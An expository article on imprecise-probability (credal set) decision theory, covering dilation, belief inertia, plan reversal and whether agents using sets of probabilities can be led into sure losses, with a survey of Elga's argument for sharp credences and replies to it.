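# Can agents that update sets of probabilities be exploited through sequences of choices?

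## Sets of probabilities and choices made over time

In the standard Bayesian account of decision-making, an agent holds one probability distribution over the ways the world might be, revises it by conditioning on new evidence, and takes the option with the highest expected utility. Models of imprecise probability replace the single distribution with a set of them. Statisticians, economists, philosophers and engineers use these models when the evidence is too thin or too mixed to support a precise probability. An agent that uses a set may form a plan, learn something, and no longer want to carry the plan out, even though it could have foreseen the change. The standard Bayesian account avoids this problem. Decision theorists disagree about how much harm the problem does, and in particular about whether a bettor can profit from it.

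### Why some agents hold a set

Suppose an agent has watched one coin land heads about half the time in a hundred tosses and knows nothing about a second coin. A Bayesian will probably give heads a probability of 1/2 for both, despite having far more evidence about the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the alternative, which is to assign the single value 1/2 to the first coin and every value from 0 to 1 to the second. As Bayesians point out, their account does reflect the difference in evidence, because one more toss would barely change the first probability but would change the second a good deal. However, this gives no reason to prefer betting on the first coin, as many people do.

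Daniel Ellsberg gave a precise example of this preference. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the reverse, so no single distribution fits both. A set of distributions that all give red a probability of 1/3, but give blue anything from 0 to 2/3, can accommodate both preferences.

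Conflicting evidence is another reason to use sets of probabilities. Suppose one expert gives each of two events a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both regard the events as independent. Averaging their opinions gives each event a probability of 1/2, so independence would require a joint probability of 1/4, but the averaged joint probability is 5/18. The average therefore introduces a correlation that neither expert believes in. Keeping both opinions in a set avoids introducing that correlation.

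The last motive comes from learning theory. A Bayesian learner can count on finding the truth only if the truth is among its hypotheses. For example, suppose a learner assumes independent tosses of a coin with a fixed bias, but the actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that will not appear in the next run, and it never improves. Any learner that is part of the world it studies has a related problem, because it cannot hold a complete model of that world. A set of distributions lets a learner commit to the regularities it can describe and leave the rest open.

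### Credal sets and how evidence changes them

The philosopher Isaac Levi called the set of distributions that represents an agent's beliefs a credal set. Mathematicians often add conditions. For example, Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, require the set to be non-empty, closed and convex, where convex means that it contains every mixture of its members. The lower expectation of a gamble is the smallest expected value that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper expectation is the largest. On one common reading, the agent will buy the gamble at any price below the lower expectation and sell it at any price above the upper one, but doesn't have to do either at prices in between.

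Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, give the example of a robot that falls down a flight of stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. The fall breaks exactly one cupcake if the stairs are ten feet high and exactly ten if they are fifteen feet high. The robot has no view on the height, so its credal set contains just two distributions. Under the first, one cupcake is broken, and each cupcake is equally likely to be the broken one. Under the second, ten are broken, and every group of ten is equally likely. The lower expectation of the number of broken cupcakes is 1 and the upper expectation is 10.

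The usual way to revise such a set is measure-by-measure updating, which conditions every distribution on the evidence and drops those that gave the evidence probability zero. Suppose a passer-by truthfully reports that the first 100 cakes are intact. The one-cake distribution gave this report a probability of 0.9, and the ten-cake distribution gave it about 0.35. After conditioning, both remain in the set, each still assigns probability 1 to its own number of breakages, and the lower and upper expectations are still 1 and 10. Even a report that the first 990 cakes are intact would not remove the ten-cake distribution, which gave that report a probability of less than one in 10²³. A report that the first 991 are intact would remove it, because it gave that report probability zero.

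Measure-by-measure updating is a convention, and there are alternatives. Caprio and colleagues hold that no single operation should be called "the" update. Halpern and Leung themselves favour likelihood updating, which weights each distribution by how well it predicted the evidence.

### Rules for choosing

An agent with one probability distribution can choose the option with the highest expected utility, but an agent with several needs a further rule, because the distributions may rank the options differently. Before it hears from any passer-by, the robot can continue with the delivery, go back for new cakes, or pay to open the box and then decide. The client will tolerate one broken cake but not ten.

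| Option | Utility if 1 is broken | Utility if 10 are broken | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | −4,999 | 4,999 |

Maxmin expected utility selects the option whose lowest expected utility across the set of probabilities is highest. Under this rule, the robot goes back because that option cannot do worse than 0.

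Minimax expected regret compares options by their regret. An option's regret in a given state is the gap between its utility and that of the best available option in that state. The agent averages each option's regret under each distribution and chooses the option whose highest average is lowest. Going back has a regret of 10,000 if only one cake is broken, and continuing has a regret of 10,000 if ten are. Checking reduces utility by 4,999 and its regret is never higher than that, so the robot checks.

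E-admissibility and maximality are more permissive, and often allow several options. An option is E-admissible if at least one distribution in the set gives it the highest expected utility. Continuing is best under the one-cake distribution and going back is best under the ten-cake distribution, so both are E-admissible, but checking is not. Maximality excludes an option only when some single rival has a higher expected utility under every distribution. It allows checking, which beats going back if one cake is broken and beats continuing if ten are. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains that maximality lets the supporting distribution change from rival to rival, while E-admissibility requires one distribution that supports the option against all of them.

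So four reasonable rules give four different verdicts on the same small bet. Some of this disagreement arises because the robot has only two distributions. If the set also contained their mixtures, checking would become E-admissible, though it would be optimal only under mixtures within about 0.0001 of an even split. But the permissive rules can disagree even when the set is convex. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, considers bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies anywhere between 28% and 70%. One option pays 2.35 whatever happens. It is the maxmin choice and passes maximality, yet for every probability in the range some other option has a higher expected utility.

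Regret depends on the menu of options, which matters for sequences of choices. If the robot gets a fourth option that doubles the stakes of continuing, with utilities of 20,000 and −20,000, the highest regret from checking rises to 14,999 while that from continuing stays at 10,000. The robot therefore switches from checking to continuing because of a new option that it does not take. Under maxmin, adding an option never changes the ranking of the existing ones.

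### Plans and later preferences

Most real choices come in sequences, and an agent can plan for them by deciding in advance what it will do after each thing it might observe. Its preferences are dynamically consistent if a plan judged best beforehand is still judged best at each later point it reaches. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, offer the example of a drug regulator that publishes an approval rule and then, with the trial data in hand, rejects a drug that meets every condition in it. A Bayesian who maximises expected utility is dynamically consistent in every decision problem. Agents with sets of probabilities in general are not. (Terms vary here. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, use "time consistency" for roughly this property and keep "dynamic consistency" for a different one.)

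Halpern and Leung illustrate the failure with a diner who is allergic to either MSG or basil but does not know which. All the food at the Italian restaurant contains basil. The Chinese restaurant serves a stir-fry with MSG, and plain rice, which is safe but gives no pleasure. The diner wants to minimise worst-case regret. At home, the best plan is to go to the Chinese restaurant and order rice, which has a worst-case regret of 5. Once the diner is seated there, the Italian meal is no longer an option, so it drops out of the comparison. Rice now has a worst-case regret of 3 and the stir-fry 2, so the diner prefers the stir-fry. The plan reverses because the menu of options has shrunk, even though the diner has received no new evidence.

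What happens next depends on the kind of agent. A naive agent ignores its future reversals, so it sets out for rice but eats the stir-fry, the plan it ranked last when it left home. A sophisticated agent foresees the reversal and works backwards from the final choice. It rules out the rice plan because it would not carry it out, compares the remaining plans, and goes to the Italian restaurant, so it misses out on its best plan. A resolute agent sticks to that plan and orders the rice, but this requires the ability to act against its preference at the time.

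Halpern and Leung cite a result by the economists Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton that, under fairly weak assumptions, every approach other than maximising expected utility can lead to dynamic inconsistency. Maxmin agents can still avoid it for a given sequence of observations if their credal set meets a condition called rectangularity.

### Four meanings of exploitation

Critics of credal sets often say that agents who hold them are exploitable. "Exploitable" refers to four different failures, and only some of them let someone make money from the agent.

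The most serious form of exploitation is a sure loss, a combination of accepted trades that loses money whatever happens. An agent that pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a coin lands heads, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it lands tails, has spent $1.20 on a pair that always returns $1. No probability distribution gives both tickets an expected value of at least 60 cents. An agent with a non-empty credal set cannot suffer a sure loss if it accepts only trades whose lower expectation is at least zero. Each of those trades has a non-negative expectation under every distribution in the set, so their total does too, whereas a total that lost money in every state would have a negative expectation. The argument still holds after measure-by-measure updating, because the same distribution, once conditioned, also gives the later trades a non-negative expectation.

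A maxmin agent that judges a trade by the worst case for everything it owns has less protection. As long as its set of probabilities stays the same, no trade it accepts can lower that worst case. But if evidence changes the set between two trades, the worst case before the change places no limit on the worst case after it, and the agent may sell something for less than it paid.

Forgoing a sure gain is milder than taking a sure loss. In a problem that Adam Elga made prominent, an agent knows nothing about a coin and is about to be offered two bets in turn. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails; bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Together they pay 5 for certain. Each bet alone has an expected value anywhere from −10 to 15, so the permissive rules allow the agent to refuse each one, and a maxmin agent that considers them separately must refuse both. An agent that refuses both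 forgoes the sure 5 but loses nothing. A sophisticated maxmin agent accepts both because it foresees that it will want B once it holds A.

An agent with a set of probabilities may also pay to avoid information. The statistician I. J. Good proved that a Bayesian never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. This result can fail for credal sets because of dilation, in which evidence widens the range of probabilities for a claim whichever way the evidence turns out. A sophisticated agent that foresees making a worse choice after looking may pay whoever controls the evidence a fee not to look. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, distinguish decision theories that permit an agent to avoid free evidence from those that require it to, and find only the permissive ones tolerable.

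Finally, an agent can reverse its plan without anyone profiting. Grünwald and Halpern describe an agent that must predict whether a variable Y is 0 or 1. It knows that Y = 1 has probability 2/3, and before predicting it sees a signal X whose relation to Y is unknown. Before seeing X, the plan with the best worst case is to ignore X and predict 1, which has a 1/3 chance of error. After the agent sees X, whatever its value, the updated set includes every possible probability that Y = 1. The choice with the best worst case is now to pick 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin, which has a 1/2 chance of error. The agent could have foreseen this change, which makes its predictions worse, but there is no counterparty to gain from it. There is a counterparty if the agent can trade on the same uncertainty, as in the ticket problem, where a ticket pays $1 if Y = 1 and the agent can buy or sell it both before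 and after seeing X.

For artificial agents, the question is whether any of these four failures occur in practice, either in systems designed to hold sets of probabilities or in language-model agents that revise their beliefs over long interactions. If they do, it also matters whether another party can cause the failure and gain from it.

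## What goes wrong when each probability is updated separately

Measure-by-measure updating applies ordinary conditioning to each distribution in the credal set, so each one is updated as a Bayesian would update it. But the range of probabilities across the set can widen no matter what the agent observes, or stay the same no matter how much evidence the agent gathers. If the agent also judges options by their worst case, a widening range can make it abandon its plans, and a bettor can then take money from it.

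### Dilation

The statistician Peter Walley gave a simple example of dilation. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way at all. Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023), in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*, put numbers on it. Each toss has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, and the probability that both land heads, p, can be anything from 0 to 1/2. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the second is p divided by 1/2, which is 2p. If the first lands tails, it is 1 − 2p. Three of the distributions in the set look like this:

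| Relation between the tosses | p | Second toss heads: before | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always differ | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always match | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

The agent starts with a precise probability of 1/2 for heads on the second toss. After the first toss, whichever way it falls, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1. Each row is ordinary Bayesian learning, in which the two later probabilities average to the earlier one, but the same result raises the probability in some rows and lowers it in others.

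Dilation can also occur in realistic settings, such as a clinical trial. In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, Gong and Meng (2017) describe a trial in which a fair draw assigns one of two treatments to Oreta and the other to Tang. Before the draw, the probability that Oreta will improve more than Tang is 1/2 by symmetry. But nobody knows which treatment is better or how reliably, so once the agent learns the result of the draw, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, whichever treatment Oreta received.

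Roger White argued that dilation shows sets of probabilities to be a defective model of belief. If an agent knows that tomorrow its range for a claim will run from 0 to 1 whatever it learns, it seems it should adopt that range today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the range is an incomplete summary of what the agent believes. In Walley's example, the ranges after heads and after tails are the same, but the distribution that gives the lowest probability after heads gives the highest after tails, so the agent's beliefs differ in the two cases. This is a good answer to White, but it is less help to a maxmin agent that holds a bet on the second toss, because the agent values that bet using only one end of the range.

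Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman worked out conditions for dilation in 1993. The conditions concern how the claim A is associated with each possible result E. Under a given distribution, the association is positive if E raises the probability of A, and negative if E lowers it. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, set out what follows. Dilation must occur if, for every possible result, the set contains both of these:

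- a distribution that gives A its lowest prior probability and under which the association is negative
- a distribution that gives A its highest prior probability and under which the association is positive.

This happens because conditioning moves one distribution's probability below the old minimum and another's above the old maximum. In Walley's example, every distribution gives heads on the second toss a probability of 1/2, so 1/2 is both the minimum and the maximum. Heads on the first toss is negatively associated with heads on the second in distributions with p below 1/4, and positively associated in those with p above 1/4. For tails on the first toss, the associations are reversed.

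In every case of dilation, each result is negatively associated with A under any distribution that gives A its lowest probability after conditioning on that result, and positively associated with A under any that gives A its highest. Dilation therefore cannot occur if A is independent of the results under every distribution in the set, that is, if the agent knows they are independent. Pedersen and Wheeler (2014) stress this point in *Demystifying Dilation*, and critics of credal sets often miss it. Merely allowing that A and the results might be independent does not prevent dilation, since Walley's set includes an independent distribution and dilates anyway.

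Pedersen and Wheeler also proposed conditions meant to pick out exactly the cases of dilation, but Nielsen and Stewart found a counterexample. In it, the probability of A ranges from 0.25 to 0.625 before the evidence, from 0.27 to 0.83 after one result, and from 0.06 to 0.92 after the other. All the associations have the required signs, but this is not dilation because the range after the first result no longer includes 0.25. For experiments with only two possible results, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) had already given an exact condition in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*.

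The reverse of dilation would be an experiment after which the new range for A always lies strictly inside the old one. Caprio and Seidenfeld prove that this cannot happen under measure-by-measure updating if the experiment has finitely many outcomes. Under any one distribution, the later probabilities average to the earlier one. So after at least one outcome, the distribution that gave A its highest probability gives it a probability at least as high, and the top of the range does not fall. An agent can still be certain of becoming more precise. If the experiment reveals whether A is true, a range of 0.4 to 0.6 narrows to exactly 0 or exactly 1, both outside the old range.

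More data does not always prevent dilation, since Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1997) show in *Divisive conditioning* that it still appears in certain statistical models as the sample grows without limit. Giving up sets of probabilities would not necessarily remove the problem either, because Eva and Stern find similar losses of opinion in a much broader class of theories in *Comparative Opinion Loss*.

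### Failure to learn

An agent can also see a great deal of relevant evidence without its range of probabilities changing, which philosophers call belief inertia. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, give the example of a coin whose bias towards heads is somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. The credal set contains one distribution for each bias, and the tosses are independent under each distribution. If the bias is 0.3, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.3 after any sequence of results. The same holds for every other bias, so after 100 tosses the range for the next one is still 0.25 to 0.75.

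If 50 of the 100 tosses land heads, the resulting sequence is about 1.8 million times as probable under a bias of 0.5 as under a bias of 0.25. But measure-by-measure updating ignores this difference and keeps both distributions, because neither gave the sequence a probability of zero.

An obvious remedy is to fill the set with distributions that respond to the tosses. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, describes a family of them with two parameters. One is γ, the initial probability of heads. The other is λ, a positive number that governs how strongly the distribution resists evidence. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

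n/(n + λ) × h/n + λ/(n + λ) × γ

This is a weighted average of the observed frequency and the starting value, in which λ acts like a number of imaginary earlier tosses. As n grows, the weight shifts to the observed frequency, so each of these distributions converges on the true chance. Halpern and Leung's distributions are the limiting case in which λ is infinite and the tosses have no effect.

Whether an agent with a set of such distributions can learn depends on λ. If λ is the same throughout the set and γ takes every value between 0 and 1, the range after n tosses has a width of λ/(n + λ). With λ = 2, 50 heads in 100 tosses narrow the range from 0 to 1 down to 0.49 to 0.51. The agent can also learn if λ varies within the set, as long as it never exceeds a fixed ceiling. Without a ceiling, the set always contains some distribution that the data have barely changed.

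Milder restrictions do not work. The philosopher James Joyce suggested two, though he did not endorse them. Every distribution would have to give heads an initial probability within a range that excludes values near 0 and 1, and give positive probability to every interval of possible biases. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* proves that, even with both restrictions, every value in the initial range is still in the range after any number of tosses. For example, suppose the initial range is 0.25 to 0.75 and the coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. A distribution with γ = 0.74 and λ = 5,000 meets both restrictions, and it still gives heads a probability of 0.7 on the next toss.

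In the most extreme case, the agent has no view about which of two hypotheses is true, so its probabilities for the first range from 0 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, a prior of 0 stays at 0 and a prior of 1 stays at 1. For priors in between, the updated probability varies continuously with the prior, so the new range is again 0 to 1. Walley accepted this as a drawback of starting from complete ignorance, and pointed out that sets of probabilities close to complete ignorance can still lead to reasonable conclusions.

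So an agent that wants to learn has to limit λ before it sees any data, which raises the question of whether it is entitled to. Bradley thinks that the speed of learning is arguably a matter of taste, and that belief inertia is no problem for a large class of sets. Vallinder objects to the view, held by Joyce, that an agent should include every distribution compatible with its evidence. An agent that has no evidence but sets a ceiling on λ goes beyond its evidence, which Joyce wanted to avoid by using sets. Vallinder argues that without such limits inertia would affect almost all of an agent's beliefs. Joyce accepts inertia in the case of the coin, on the grounds that someone who knows nothing about its bias also knows nothing about how tosses should change their opinion. Vallinder acknowledges that the inertia objection applies to one reason for using sets, and not to sets as such. Anyone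 willing to choose a ceiling can avoid the problem.

An inert agent misses out on gains. Suppose Halpern and Leung's coin lands heads 70 times in 100. Most observers would then value a ticket that pays $1 if the next toss lands heads at around $0.70, but an inert maxmin agent will still refuse to buy it for $0.30. However, a bettor cannot take money from the agent by trading the ticket back and forth, because the lowest value the agent puts on the ticket never changes.

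### Plan reversal

Dilation is more harmful once the agent has to act. In Grünwald and Halpern's prediction problem, the credal set contains every joint distribution of X and Y under which Y = 1 has probability 2/3, and the agent loses 1 if its prediction is wrong. Before seeing X, it can compare complete plans by their highest expected loss across the set. After seeing X, it can compare the actions in those plans for the observed value, using the conditioned distributions. The figures in the last column are the same for either value of X.

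| Plan | Highest expected loss before seeing X | Highest expected loss after seeing X |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Always predict 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Predict that Y equals X | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Beforehand, no plan has a better worst case than always predicting 1, because the set includes distributions that make X and Y independent, and with those even the best prediction is wrong a third of the time.

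Suppose the agent sees that X = 1. Under one distribution in the set, X always equals Y, so Y is certainly 1. Under another, X always differs from Y, so Y is certainly 0. Predicting either 0 or 1 is therefore certain to be wrong under some distribution, whereas a coin toss is wrong half the time under all of them. So the agent tosses the coin, and it would do the same if X were 0.

The reversal happens because the agent now takes the worst case separately for each value of X. When X = 1, the worst case for predicting 1 is that X and Y always differ. When X = 0, it is that they always match. No distribution in the set combines these two worst cases, because Y would then never be 1, and the agent knows that Y = 1 has a probability of 2/3. Before seeing X, the agent has to judge the whole plan by one distribution at a time, so that knowledge protects it. After seeing X, it no longer does. (Grünwald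 and Halpern describe the difference as one between two games, in which an imaginary bookie chooses the distribution either before or after X is revealed.)

### From a reversal to a sure loss

In the ticket problem, a bettor can profit from this reversal by trading tickets with the agent before and after it sees X. Each ticket pays $1 if Y = 1. Grünwald and Halpern do not consider trades, so the calculation here is original, but it uses their credal set.

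A naive maxmin agent judges each offer by the worst case for everything it would then own. The bettor first offers the ticket for $0.60. Every distribution in the set gives the ticket an expected value of $0.67, so the agent buys it. Then the agent sees X. Whichever value X has, the probability that Y = 1 now ranges from 0 to 1, so the ticket's lowest expected value is $0. The bettor offers $0.10 for it, and the agent sells.

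| Offer | Worst case if the agent refuses | Worst case if it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Before X: buy the ticket for $0.60 | $0 | +$0.07 |
| After X: sell the ticket for $0.10 | −$0.60 | −$0.50 |

The worst cases are expected changes from the agent's starting wealth. At the end, the agent has no ticket and has lost $0.50, whatever X and Y turn out to be. The bettor has gained $0.50 without risk and without knowing anything about X or Y. At more extreme prices the loss approaches $0.67 per ticket, and the bettor can repeat this with new tickets.

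This result depends on several assumptions, including that the agent applies maxmin to its total holdings. If it judged the sale in isolation, it would compare gaining a certain $0.10 with giving up a ticket that might be worth $1. The lowest expected value of that trade is −$0.90, so the agent would refuse. E-admissibility and maximality allow it either to sell or to keep the ticket. An agent that minimises its highest expected regret, and has to either keep the ticket or sell it, would turn down $0.10 but accept anything above $0.50. This agent would also pay up to $0.67 for the ticket beforehand, so a bettor can still take nearly $0.17 from it for certain.

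The calculation also assumes that the agent doesn't look ahead. If it expected to sell the ticket for $0.10, it would decline to buy it for $0.60, because it would lose $0.50. To expect this, it would have to know its own habits and anticipate the second offer.

Finally, the bettor has to be able to trade both before and after the agent sees the signal. A bettor who can trade only after the agent has seen X can buy the ticket very cheaply but risks it being worthless, while one who can trade only beforehand has to sell the ticket for less than its expected value.

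A naive maxmin agent is exposed to a sure loss whenever a signal with finitely many values strictly dilates a claim, even if the relation between X and Y is partly known. The claim's lowest probability then falls whichever value the agent sees. A bettor can therefore sell the agent a ticket on the claim for slightly less than the ticket's old lowest expected value, and buy it back for slightly more than the new one.

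A failure to learn can also lead to a certain loss. In the earlier example of the coin with a bias between 0.25 and 0.75, suppose the agent is offered a ticket that pays $1 if the hundredth toss matches the majority of the first 99. Before any tosses, the probability of a match is at least 1/2 whatever the bias, so the agent will pay $0.45. After 99 tosses, the ticket has become a bet on heads or on tails. The agent has learned nothing about the bias, so the ticket's lowest expected value is $0.25. The agent sells it for $0.30 and loses $0.15 for certain.

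### Other update rules have their own anomalies

Replacing measure-by-measure updating with a different rule might avoid these problems. Gong and Meng compare that method with two rules from the theory of belief functions, which correspond to a special class of credal sets. Dempster's rule sets the upper probability of A given B by dividing the highest probability of "A and B" by the highest probability of B. The geometric rule sets the lower probability by dividing the lowest probability of "A and B" by the lowest probability of B. To find the other end of the range, each rule applies its formula to "not A" and subtracts the result from 1. Neither rule is equivalent to conditioning each distribution separately, because the two probabilities in each ratio may come from different distributions.

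Dempster's rule handles the ticket problem well. It divides the highest probability that X and Y are both 1, which is 2/3, by the highest probability that X = 1, which is 1, so the upper probability that Y = 1 given X = 1 is 2/3. The lower probability is also 2/3, and both are the same for X = 0. The agent therefore still values the ticket at $0.67 and refuses to sell it for $0.10. The geometric rule gives no answer here, because the lowest probability of each value of X is zero.

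However, Dempster's rule can also make a probability precise when the evidence doesn't justify it. In an example that Gong and Meng take from the statistician Andrew Gelman, a boxer fights a wrestler, and the agent has no idea who will win. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A witness then reports whether exactly one of the statements "the boxer won" and "the coin landed heads" is true. Whichever answer the witness gives, Dempster's rule narrows the probability that the boxer won from the whole range between 0 and 1 to exactly 1/2. Measure-by-measure updating leaves that range unchanged, but dilates the probability that the coin landed heads.

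The three prisoners problem is worse for both alternatives. One of three condemned prisoners, A, B and C, will receive parole, and the choice is random. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed. If A is the lucky one, the guard can name either B or C, and nobody knows how the guard would choose. Applying the three rules to the probability that A lives gives these results:

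| Rule | Before the guard answers | After either answer |
|---|---|---|
| Measure-by-measure updating | 1/3 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Dempster's rule | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Geometric rule | 1/3 | 0 |

An agent that follows Dempster's rule will accept $0.40 for a ticket that pays $1 if A lives, then buy it back for $0.45 once the guard has answered. One that follows the geometric rule will buy the ticket for $0.30 and later sell it for $0.05. Both agents lose money whatever happens, and each trade looks favourable on its own when it is made, so the loss does not depend on maxmin or on how the agent treats its total holdings. Gong and Meng reserve the term "sure loss" for cases like these, in which the new range lies entirely above or below the old one after every possible result. In the ticket problem, measure-by-measure updating does not cause a sure loss in this sense, because the old value of 2/3 lies inside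 the new range.

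## The case for holding a single probability

Measure-by-measure updating, Dempster's rule and the geometric rule can each lead an agent into a guaranteed loss. One response is to give up the set and hold a single probability distribution. The philosopher Adam Elga gives another reason to do so, arguing that an agent with a set can choose badly even when it learns nothing.

### Two bets and a sure $5

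In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) considers an agent whose probability for some claim H, such as rain tomorrow, ranges from 10% to 80%. Someone offers it Bet A, which loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise, and then Bet B, which wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. The agent knows in advance that it will be offered both bets. It cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and does not change its opinion of H between the bets.

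Taking both bets guarantees a $5 gain. The agent need not take both, because an agent who is nearly sure of H would do better with Bet B alone. But refusing both is worse than accepting both, whether or not H is true. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent will therefore accept at least one.

An agent with a single probability x for H always accepts at least one of the two bets. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25x dollars, which is positive when x is below 60%. Bet B has an expected value of 25x − 10 dollars, which is positive when x is above 40%. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions.

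For the agent with a set of probabilities, the expected value of Bet A ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to $10. If the agent applies E-admissibility or maximality to each bet as it is offered, it may refuse Bet A because of one distribution and Bet B because of another. Isaac Levi saw that his theory allowed this and accepted it, because he thought an agent need not follow the same distribution in different choices. Elga finds the result absurd but admits he has no further argument for the premise.

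No evidence arrives between the two bets, so the case tests only how the agent chooses. Replacing measure-by-measure updating with another rule would make no difference. The failure is also milder than the sure loss in the ticket problem, because the agent only forgoes a gain.

### Rules that would rescue the set

A defender of credal sets needs a rule that forbids refusing both bets. The midpoint rule does this by treating a range of 10% to 80% as a probability of 45%, which gives Bet A a value of $3.75 and Bet B a value of $1.25. Elga objects that the rule defeats the purpose of having a range. It sets a price of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true, but evidence too thin to justify a probability of exactly 45% is also too thin to justify that price. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, quotes a related complaint from Cian Dorr that nothing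 seems to distinguish an agent who always acts on one chosen member of a set from an agent who holds only that distribution.

A worse problem for the midpoint rule is that its bets may not match those of any agent with a single probability. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) credits this point to the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose an agent knows nothing about the three horses in a race. Each horse's probability of winning runs from 0 to 1, so the midpoint is 1/2. If the agent judges tickets one at a time, it will pay $0.45 for a ticket on each horse that returns $1 if that horse wins. It will then have spent $1.35 to get back $1.

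Elga considers three subtler rules, called Narrow, Plan and Sequence. Under Narrow, acting changes the agent's beliefs. When the agent refuses Bet A, its range shrinks to 60% to 80%, the part that supports the refusal, and it will then want Bet B. But the agent has learned nothing about H that would justify this change. Similarly, if its range of probabilities for rain is wide enough to permit wearing either a poncho or a suede jacket, putting on the poncho would make it confident of rain.

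Under Plan, an agent that refuses Bet A plans to accept Bet B and then does so, without changing its beliefs. Elga compares two situations for Sally, who cares only about money. In one, she has refused Bet A and faces Bet B. In the other, Bet B is the only bet she is ever offered. Her beliefs and the money at stake are the same in both, yet Plan lets her refuse Bet B only when it is offered alone. If breaking a plan costs Sally nothing, Elga thinks a rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors, though theorists of resolute choice disagree.

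Under Sequence, each refusal is permissible on its own, but refusing both bets is not. Elga uses the example of Sally against this rule too. Refusing Bet B would complete a forbidden sequence in one of her situations but not in the other, although the two situations don't differ in anything she cares about.

### Maxmin with foresight

Elga's 2010 paper included maxmin expected utility among the rules that often allow an agent to refuse both bets. Elga withdrew this claim in his errata and credited Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with the correction. In *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, Mahtani (2016) calculates the results for a probability range of 10% to 80%. The table gives the lowest expected value of the agent's total position.

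| Earlier choice | Then accept Bet B | Then refuse Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted Bet A | $5 | −$5 |
| Refused Bet A | −$7.50 | $0 |

An agent will accept Bet B if it has accepted Bet A, and refuse Bet B if it has refused Bet A. If the agent foresees this, its choice about Bet A is a choice between a certain $5 and nothing, so it accepts both bets.

Sally's case does not count against maxmin either. A maxmin agent refuses Bet B both when it has already refused Bet A and when Bet B is offered alone. It accepts Bet B only when it already holds Bet A, and its position is then different because Bet B cancels the risk from Bet A.

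So maxmin meets Elga's challenge, as long as the agent looks ahead. But according to the errata, a maxmin agent will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

### Which premise to deny

Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga has not justified the main premise. The agent decides about one bet at a time, so it never chooses between taking both bets and taking neither. The premise is therefore not an application of dominance, the principle that an agent should never choose an option when another is better whatever happens, though it looks like one.

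Chandler proposes a weaker premise. It applies only to agents that know their own credal set, expect to keep the same range for H, and expect to remember their first choice and choose rationally at the second. Maxmin satisfies this premise for any range. If the lowest probability of H is above 40%, an agent that refuses Bet A will take Bet B. If the lowest probability is 40% or less, refusing Bet A has a worst case of $0 or less, while accepting it has a worst case of at least $5, so the agent accepts it.

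E-admissibility violates even the weaker premise. Suppose one distribution in the set gives H probability 1, another gives it probability 0, and both give the agent an even chance of accepting Bet B later, whatever it does now. Under the first distribution, refusing Bet A has an expected value of $7.50 and accepting it has an expected value of −$2.50, so the agent may refuse. It may then refuse Bet B because refusing is best under the second distribution. This is a problem for defenders of permissive rules, since an agent that looks ahead can still forgo the $5.

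In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) also reject the principles of rationality behind Elga's argument as too strong. They hold that an agent with a set of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions without following those principles.

Moss denies that refusing both bets is always irrational. On her view, an agent with a set of probabilities can identify with one of them when it acts and with another after a genuine change of mind. Mahtani accepts that such changes can be reasonable, especially if much time passes or the agent has struggled with the question. But Elga's bets come in quick succession, and H can be a claim hardly worth agonising over.

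Sud accepts Elga's constraints but argues that a rule can meet them. Under this rule, Forward Looking, an agent may take an option if it belongs to a plan that some distribution ranks best. But the agent must avoid an option that might lead to a plan no distribution ranks best if an alternative carries no such risk. Accepting Bet A rules out refusing both bets, which no distribution ranks best, so the agent must accept it. The agent may then accept or refuse Bet B. The rule doesn't depend on past choices, so it treats Sally the same in both situations. Sud proves that it works for any finite series of two-way choices between bets on a single claim.

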